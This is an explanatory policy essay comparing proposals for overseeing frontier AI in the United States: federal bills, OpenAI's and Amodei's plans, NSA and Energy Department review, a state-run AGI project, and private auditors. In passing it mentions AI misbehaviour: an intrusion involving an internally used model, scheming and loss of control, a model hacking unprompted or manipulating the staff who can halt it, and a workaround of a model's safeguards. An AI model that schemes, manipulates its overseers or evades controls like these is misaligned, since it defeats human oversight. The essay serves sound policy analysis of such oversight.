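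Any such law also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's plan and the American AI Security Act, the developer could then release the model. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means Congress could remove the check by underfunding the office, without voting to repeal anything. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan, saying the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If the model had to wait instead, an underfunded office would hold up the whole industry, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger budget or for weaker tests.

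A block on release would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A civilian regulator would therefore need access to a model once its developer starts using it internally, and perhaps from the start of training.

### Three federal texts

Three federal proposals would set up parts of such a system, but none is settled. As of 4 December 2026, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors was rewriting it, the SAFE AI Act was an outline, and the MONITOR Act was a day old.

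Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four other members. The bill's requirements depend on the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing risks.

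A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a plan for the Commerce Secretary to appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license the private auditors that check developers. The under secretary would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules: minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, rules for the auditors, and definitions of which changes to a model or framework are big enough to matter. The summary's description of the post does not include a power to refuse a model. The under secretary could raise the thresholds of compute, revenue and spending above which developers are covered, but an official who could only raise them would have trouble responding if smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models.

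Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the bill text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

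The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and wants outsiders to check the work. The government would have emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. This power is narrower than pre-release approval because the government would have to identify a danger before acting. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text, so its thresholds and dates could change.

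Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he presents it as a major package of rules for overseeing the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The emphasis on development matches his October call for protocols and monitors while frontier models are still being built. He wants federal oversight to deal with catastrophic misuse, attacks on the financial system and threats to personal privacy. Including privacy would take a regulator well beyond the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

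The sponsors have moved closer together on state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because of its effect on state laws. In the November summary, Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also set a minimum that states could exceed.

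California may build its own regulator. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If Congress sets only a minimum, California could do all of this.

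The federal bills will be hard to pass. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, passing a bill would take four Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. Wiblin thinks that many votes would be hard to find for a strong bill at today's level of concern, though he expects narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, to do better.

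### What OpenAI and Amodei ask for

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The plan would make CAISI a permanent institution by law, with a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI would have access to classified computing and be able to hire quickly at competitive pay. Compulsory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the plan sets no date. Developers would not have to resubmit a model after every small update, because the rules would define which changes need a new evaluation.

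The plan adds some checks that don't depend on a model's release. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers' progress towards recursive self-improvement, their most capable internal deployments, and their security. CAISI would pass what it learned to policymakers, who could decide on further measures. OpenAI also wants a single national framework that overrides state laws on the same frontier risks, a position that conflicts with the newer bills in Congress.

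The plan asks companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", wording that would not clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion a few weeks later.

Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further. According to Common Dreams, he would require developers to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access", and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

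He also suggests that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. The aim is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement so that people stay involved. Without such a rule, a developer that finished a model much better at AI research than its last one could use it to start building the next one the same day. With the wait, the older model and human staff would have to continue that work for two or three months while evaluators studied the new model.

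The wait limits how many times the cycle can repeat. Even if building each model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. This is a loose limit. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The wait would also do little good unless the evaluators found problems during it and the regulator could then extend it. The regulator would have to decide what counts as a new model, or developers could avoid the wait by releasing a series of updates. It would also need to see how staff use models inside the company, because the rule concerns internal work.

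Some critics doubt Amodei's intentions more than his proposals. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of the outline but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block models. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it, which seems a fair test. Amodei has said he will make passing such measures one of his top priorities, ideally at the federal level and with states largely free to go further. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

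### Where the regulator would sit

The Commerce Department is the easiest place to start. CAISI is already there, and both the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's plan build on the department. But Commerce also promotes American business, and CAISI's present mandate includes resisting foreign regulation of American technology. An under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would find it hard to block a model the Secretary wanted released.

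Other departments have different strengths. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already handle nuclear secrets. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the programme would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models before putting them on the market. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

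ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, favors an independent agency. Written when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, the proposal would move that office out of the Commerce Department. Commissioners would run the agency, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The President would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, for staggered terms. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from developers could pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration. This would make the agency less dependent on Congress for money, but more dependent on the companies it regulates.

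The agency would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting systems down. Data centres and cloud companies with capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence. The agency would automatically approve products similar to those already licensed.

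The compute licence would apply to data centres far too small to train a frontier model alone. A data centre at the compute limit would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Licensing these sites would help to catch a developer that split a training run across many of them, but the agency would also have to license many data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

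ControlAI would also ban some capabilities even in models below the thresholds: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from their environments, and improving and developing other AI systems. The last ban would be very disruptive if the agency applied it strictly, because frontier models already write some of their developers' code. An expert board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI accepts that Congress might choose Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security instead, or a committee of several agencies. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

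Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, models her proposal on bank supervision. A national bank needs a federal charter to do business, and federal examiners then supervise the whole company. Her National AI Charter Act, which she released as a framework on 1 October 2026 but has not introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to get charters too and renew them every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, that would oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

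A charter has a clear advantage over a licence for each model because it gives the supervisor authority over the company at all times. The supervisor could ask about research or internal deployment without waiting for a release.

Jayapal's version would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, require union and public-interest representatives on their boards, and prohibit them from using copyrighted work without permission and payment. Each of these ideas has supporters, but each also gives another group a reason to oppose the bill. The framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter. The new authority could approve companies worth less than $1 billion, but Congress would have to approve larger ones, including the main frontier developers. Their right to operate would then depend more on a political vote than on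 the judgment of technical staff.

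## The case for putting security agencies in charge

Congress could put agencies that already deal with spies, weapons and cyberattacks in charge of overseeing advanced AI, instead of building a civilian regulator. These include the National Security Agency, the rest of the intelligence community, the Defense Department, and the parts of the Energy Department that look after nuclear weapons. Supporters most fear that a model will help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, or that a foreign government will steal its weights. These agencies would have to respond if that happened, so supporters think they should also check the model beforehand.

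### What these agencies already have

Much of the case for security agencies is that testing AI models requires secret knowledge. A tester needs classified answers to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons, and also needs to know who might misuse the model and what they can already do. Advice that adds little to the danger from a hostile state, because the state worked it out years ago, could make a small group much more dangerous. The test may also have to stay secret, because developers could learn from a published list of questions how to pass, and other readers could infer which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

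This argument is weaker for biology, where journals publish much of the relevant research, and for hacking, where private companies employ many skilled people. It also supports government testing in general more than it supports putting security agencies in charge. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, expects that getting classified information would be cumbersome for private auditors, but thinks CAISI would face fewer obstacles.

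The need to protect model weights is a stronger argument for putting security agencies in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. In June 2025, Rep. Josh Gottheimer and three House colleagues introduced a bill that would direct the NSA to write a security playbook for American AI (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly have a similar bill (ExecutiveGov, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*). But the NSA could give this advice without deciding which models companies may release.

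Security agencies have far more money than CAISI. Sexton puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press' later figure. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency in Homeland Security, for the 2027 fiscal year. That is nearly 180 times Sexton's figure for CAISI, but most of it is unrelated to testing frontier models. MeriTalk reports that the proposal includes at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing of civilian agencies.

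Security agencies also have experience passing on urgent warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to alert the President and other top officials to national security threats. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She suggests a version for dangerous AI capabilities, with the NSA transmitting the messages. It would have helped in the Hugging Face case only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the alarm of 27 June as serious and sent a warning.

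### Coordination by the Director of National Intelligence

The Trump administration has put a security official in charge of coordinating AI policy, but has not given him new regulatory powers. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, who heads the US intelligence community as Director of National Intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

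The White House has released little about how the force works. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter with three vice chairs: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

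The force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. If that period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. This requirement could close part of the reporting gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed, but the force can only recommend it. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also consider how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to incidents.

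The force cannot demand a model or block one, so its influence would come mainly through members and agencies with their own powers. The Justice Department, for instance, announced its own AI task force on 5 November to act as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises the memorandum, which says prosecutors should notify the department's task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This could stop two offices from unknowingly working on the same case, but it could also give political appointees an early chance to discourage a case.

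Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, has pointed to its approach to managing risk, and the Federal Reserve's, as possible models for AI. He expects oversight to develop through dialogue, but he also told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Representative Trahan criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. This criticism of its design seems right, because a later president could dissolve the force or ignore its advice.

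### Mandatory review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill of November 2026, would give a security agency power over releases. The Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to submit a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

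The NSA would review AI models for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, looking for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

Suppose a developer submits a model and the NSA finds that it can plan an attack on a water system. The NSA recommends a stronger filter, and the developer generally has to add it before deploying the model. But if the government does not finish its review in time, the developer can deploy without the filter, even if testers are already worried.

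The deadline makes the definition of a substantial modification very important. A broad definition would send the NSA many minor updates, making it more likely to miss deadlines, while a narrow one would let developers add dangerous abilities after the first review. MeriTalk's account suggests that the duty begins with release or deployment, so the bill might not cover models that developers keep internal.

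The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Gottheimer expects that the next Congress could act early on issues including national security and critical infrastructure.

### Testing in the Energy Department

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a wider review in the Energy Department that would also be compulsory. Their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 29 September 2025, might require developers to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they built the system, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

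Their list of harms includes attacks on infrastructure and the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, but also loss of control, "scheming behavior" by AI systems, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. A developer could not deploy an advanced system until it had shown that it complied with the programme. A delay under this bill would therefore generally keep the model off the market, whereas a delay under the American AI Security Act would eventually favour the developer.

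Besides its nuclear expertise, the Energy Department has some experience of testing AI. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform where utilities and other energy organisations can upload a model and attack it to see whether it leaks data or is easy to manipulate. This experience is useful, but testing whether a model is safe for a grid operator to use is different from testing whether it could help someone attack the grid.

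The Hawley-Blumenthal bill appears not to have advanced since its introduction. More recent proposals give the department a smaller role. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the department share a testbed programme with NIST and the National Science Foundation, and given CAISI up to $100 million a year to evaluate AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

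### A project run by the state

The government could also take control of development itself by running a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how the government could run such a project and make it less dangerous, but doesn't argue for one. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct the supply of materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might use it to monopolise the compute needed for frontier training without formally nationalising any company, though people dispute whether this would work in practice.

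In her design, a civilian board of technical experts would have binding authority under an act of Congress. She would model appointments partly on those to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but the AGI project would have to follow its own board's.

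The project would need the board's approval before and after the main stage of training, before internal deployment, and before giving a model access to more systems, data or compute. Each time, technical staff would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Between these checkpoints, even junior technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The staff might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The board would make the final decision on resuming training.

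Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. They could answer to a special inspector general, like the one that monitored American reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. Another team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate this team from the people who manage the risks, so that the desire to go ahead did not bias the estimates. She acknowledges that no well-established methods exist for making these estimates.

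A verification arm would work outside the core project, perhaps at Sandia, an Energy Department laboratory. It would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI, such as monitoring energy use for signs of an unauthorised training run. Because this work reveals little about the models, the staff would need less strict security clearances and could collaborate with other countries.

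State control would cover training and internal deployment more fully than the NSA's review. It would also end the race among American companies, so one set of rules for pausing could apply to all frontier work in the country. But the race with other countries would continue, and might be the government's reason for starting such a project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

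Hastings-Woodhouse expects that pauses will probably be necessary, because scientists may be able to train very advanced models before they can make a convincing case that the models are safe. A president who had promised to win the race would then have to accept a pause ordered by a board that he or his predecessor had appointed. With binding authority, the board would be in a stronger position than the four physicists who advised the US government's Interim Committee on using the atomic bomb in 1945. They were not full members, and the committee could disregard their advice. But a president could still appoint board members who were unlikely to object.

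### Secrecy and conflicting roles

Officials can act quickly under national security powers, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether they used those powers well. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton says another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but got very different treatment, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after its falling-out with the Pentagon.

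The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that by then a legal technology company had sued and members of Congress from both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Sexton notes that the administration never explained what had made the model safe. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so the episode also shows that a civilian department can be opaque when acting on security grounds.

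Allies would have particular reason to worry about a review by the NSA, because they would often have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence, and because the NSA also spies on foreign governments. A foreign ministry choosing an American model might suspect that the NSA had used its access to look for weaknesses to exploit later. Even if the suspicion were wrong, it could make allies less willing to rely on American reviews and more inclined to insist on their own.

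The agencies also want to use the models they would judge. A June 2026 national security memorandum directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also includes provisions on controlling vendors, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The Pentagon's main AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, says its mission is to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Its head reports to Michael, a vice chair of Clayton's force. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it could face pressure to approve a model the military needed or to obstruct a supplier the department disliked.

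Supporters can reply that soldiers and spies have a strong interest in reliable models because they would suffer if the models failed. This is a good reason to expect security agencies to test carefully for reliability, but a weaker reason to expect them to test for harms to other people. For example, a model could work perfectly for the military and also help criminals break into hospitals.

A security agency may also overlook harms outside its usual work. The NSA's review would focus on cyberattacks and certain weapons, and might barely cover privacy or jobs. It could also miss some dangerous behaviour if testers measured how well a model can hack but not whether it hacks without being asked. Congress could write a broader mandate, as Hawley and Blumenthal tried to do. But an intelligence agency would be an odd choice to judge threats to Americans' civil liberties, and it has no special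 skill in measuring effects on the labour market.

### Keeping secrets without hiding the decision

One remedy for secrecy is tiered disclosure, which gives different groups different amounts of information. The public could learn whether a model passed, what kind of danger testers found and whether the developer fixed it. The developer would get enough detail to fix the problem, cleared members of Congress could see the full report, and allies could see parts of it under intelligence-sharing agreements.

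Hastings-Woodhouse points to a precedent in the Defense Department. The Defense Secretary must send Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year, and the department must publish them within 60 days, except for material that would threaten national security. Under such a rule, an agency might remove embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. An inspector general with access to the full version could check the redactions, but twice-yearly reports would come too late to correct a mistake about a model due for release next week.

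A small unit with security clearances could also work beside a civilian body. Sexton wants the intelligence community, Homeland Security and other agencies with relevant secrets to take part in evaluations, whether CAISI or licensed auditors run the process. To test for nuclear risks, for example, the unit could compare a model's answers with classified designs and tell the civilian body how much the model would help someone build a weapon, without revealing the correct answers. Civilian staff would do the rest of the testing and decide whether to allow the model's release.

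This arrangement addresses most of the argument from classified knowledge, because a body can use secret evidence without being a security agency. It also keeps the final decision away from an agency that wants to use the model. Its main drawback is that civilian officials might have to block a model because of a finding they could not examine. Giving a few senior officials clearances would help, and so would letting a judge see the evidence in private if the developer appealed. The civilian body would also need enough technical staff of its own to question the unit's conclusions. Sexton thinks CAISI would need at least $100 million a year for its part in compulsory vetting.

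## The case for private auditors under government supervision

A civilian regulator or a security agency would have to hire people who can test frontier models, and many of those people work for AI companies or a few nonprofits. The government could instead leave most of the testing to private auditors, either firms or nonprofits. It would decide who may audit and punish auditors that file false reports. In stronger versions of this design, it would also require developers to undergo an audit.

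### Why the testing might be private

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, apart from access to the models, the scarcest resource an oversight body would need is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. They think this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know the government side well. The Hugging Face inquiry fits their account, since the investigators came from METR and another nonprofit, although this is partly because OpenAI chose whom to let in.

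Private auditors can also adapt faster than an agency. A nonprofit can hire researchers without following civil service rules, and it can rewrite a test the day after a new model makes the old one useless. A federal agency that has put a test into a regulation usually has to publish a draft of any change, invite comments and respond to them first.

Some private testers already examine models that the public can't use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out as it works. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies and to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release something, so it covered internal deployment.

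But the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The terms were similar in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its account. An auditor without legal backing depends on the developer for access to information and permission to publish its findings.

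Government supervision is supposed to supply the authority that private auditors lack. The state can require tests, remove dishonest auditors from an approved list and prosecute fraud without running every test itself. It would still need some experts, because officials who can't tell a good audit from a bad one won't catch a false report. But rechecking a sample of audits would take far fewer people than testing every model, which is probably the best argument for the arrangement.

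### The White House Accord

The version with the least state involvement relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

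The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main commitments, which the accord calls four layers. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

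Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company can therefore choose an auditor whose methods it likes. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's reports or send them to the government.

The companies accepted deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA, they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their promise about the board is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim to" have the committee meet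 by 31 January to review compliance.

The auditor should therefore arrive up to a month before the standards it is supposed to check. This could work if its first job is to comment on the draft standards, but it would then be auditing rules it had helped write.

The accord contains no penalty for a company that misses a date or hires a weak auditor. The signatories say that, as the technology develops, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law would have to specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads its report.

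### California and Illinois

California has started by addressing who qualifies to audit AI. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which together create a supervised profession of AI auditors. Neither law requires companies to seek independent testing, which CIO Dive notes they could already do.

Under SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state recognises expert auditors of AI risks as independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspension and removal by 1 January 2028. Applicants must set out their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The organisations may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the developers they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. When deciding whether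 to remove an organisation, the agency can consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

Each designated organisation must also report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers the organisation's methods and any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The organisation may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Because these reports are about the auditors, officials might learn little from them about any particular model.

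SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The main incentive for developers is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

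An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. It also counted any assessment of a model against an "advanced safety standard" as an audit. The final law defines an audit more narrowly, as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 53, the main state law for frontier developers, companies write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company had kept its promises even if those promises were too weak.

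AB 1405 adds a register of auditors, which the agency must set up by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out one of these audits without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must give the company a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law, and must turn down work if a financial or business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

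Legislators also weakened this bill's rule on auditors going to work for companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job within 12 months of the audit. The final version only prohibits seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and immediately apply to the company.

Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the annual budget the Associated Press reported for CAISI. California's register would cover auditors of many kinds of AI, and registration fees would help pay for it, but doing more than keeping a list would still require a substantial budget.

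Unlike the two California laws, Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. California's criteria for designating auditors are due on January 1, 2028, so if the agency finishes on time, developers could choose a California-vetted auditor for their Illinois audits.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Auditors who compete for business have a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. A single body for the whole industry would remove that choice. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is such a body for American stockbrokers. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, which means that the industry pays for it and a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

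Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Participation would be voluntary at first but, once the process had proved effective, would be required to deploy a model in the United States.

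That last step would turn a testing service into a form of pre-release approval. It is also unclear who would decide that the process had proved itself. If developers had a say, those that expected trouble from a compulsory process would have a reason to prolong the voluntary stage. Setting a date for the change in law would avoid this, but might make the process compulsory before the tests were good enough.

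Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, modeled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The 30-day review and the move from voluntary to compulsory participation come from Hassabis's proposal, and the White House plan may have differed. The accord that Trump signed in September did not create a body like FINRA. It commits the companies to meeting and setting standards together, which is part of what a self-regulatory organization does, but no agency supervises them.

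### Five design problems

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body that reports to the SEC could be reasonable. They identify five problems its designers would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Nguyen and colleagues worry that auditors would not be independent because the companies they audit would pay them, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The problem is worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor who upset one could lose a large share of its income. FINRA tries to protect its independence with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues don't think this is enough, because the public members' interests can change over time and pull the board away from its public purpose.

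They would instead keep AI companies' money out of the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and have the companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. The suggested pairing is RAND, which can do classified research, and a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

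A developer could pay for the computers used to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, but even if it wanted an easier test, it would have no financial hold over the people who set the passing score. This would be an improvement on a body with a single industry-funded budget. However, the proposal doesn't specify who would provide the neutral money, and it also calls for multi-year financial commitments from developers, so the evaluators could still depend partly on the industry.

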